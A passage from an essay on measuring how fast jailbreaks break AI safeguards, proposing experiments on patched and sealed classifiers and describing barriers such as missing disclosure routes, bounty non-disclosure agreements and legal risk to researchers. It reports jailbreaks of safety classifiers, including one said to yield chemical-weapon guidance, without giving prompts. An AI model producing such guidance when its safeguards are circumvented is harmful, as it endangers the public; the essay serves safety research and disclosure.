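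| All three groups break more often, by the same factor, when a new tool arrives | Hazard follows the date |
| Hazard falls among classifiers nobody has broken yet, but not in the frozen group as a whole | Weak safeguards are dropping out |

More than one claim could be partly right. The Red Queen hypothesis predicts that the patched group will keep improving against the launch-day tools, but will do no better against current tools than it did at launch.

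*P2Patch* reports an experiment on ordinary software that comes close to the patched group. An AI agent attacked patches that had already stopped the original exploit, and after each success it faced a further patch. It got round 41% of the first patches, then 37%, 53% and 50% in later rounds. Patching could have hardened the programs even though these rates don't fall steadily, because only programs whose patches had just failed went on to the next round. The number of cases shrank from 99 to 41, 15 and 8, and those left were probably the hardest to fix. Attacking all 99 in every round would have avoided this bias.

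The experiment has weaknesses too. The sealed classifiers are built the same way as the public ones, so some of what attackers learn from the public ones will also work on them, and the study would underestimate how much learning matters. People might ignore research classifiers without a prize for breaking them, and small classifiers may not behave like the ones that large companies defend. Ten hours per classifier over five rounds comes to 12,000 hours, more than three times the effort in Anthropic's 2025 public challenge, so most of the attacks would have to be automated, with human experts working on a random sample.

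### What stands in the way

Companies already hold some of the data that a register would need, but outsiders struggle to add to it or see it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a definite route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI (then called xAI) a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. A jailbreak that nobody acknowledges has no confirmed discovery date and may never get a patch date.

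Where a route for reporting jailbreaks does exist, a non-disclosure agreement often covers it. Anthropic forbids participants in its biology bounty to reveal jailbreaks without permission, even after the company has fixed them. The agreement for OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. The companies have a good reason to keep a working jailbreak secret, but a permanent ban also hides the fact that a break happened. This biases the public record, because these programmes pay for the universal jailbreaks that a study of safeguards would count. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open, letting anyone submit without signing an agreement and publish after coordinating the timing with the company.

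Developers usually grade jailbreak reports themselves, often by unpublished rules, and have a reason to give them low grades. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to do the grading and to publish how often people find jailbreaks in each model and how long the fixes take. They have a stake in this, since Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. The clearinghouse's statistics would fill several of the register's fields, but analysts would also need the hours spent on attacks and a list of the safeguards that nobody broke.

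Researchers may also face legal risk. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) warned in a policy brief that leading companies' terms of service prohibit outside safety research, which exposes researchers to bans or lawsuits. In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would stop seeking criminal charges for good-faith security research, but an executive at HackerOne, which runs bug bounties, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. HackerOne (2026) launched a safe harbour in January, under which companies promise not to sue good-faith testers. It covers only testing of systems owned by companies that join.

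OpenAI may already be privately gathering data for a useful comparison. In July, OpenAI (2026) made its biology bounty permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, so testers can earn the same amount, in the same months, for breaking the older system or the newer one. The two systems' safeguards may differ in strength, and testers may prefer the newer target, so the comparison would still need records of effort. OpenAI could publish the version, the hours of attack and the date of each break without revealing any prompts.
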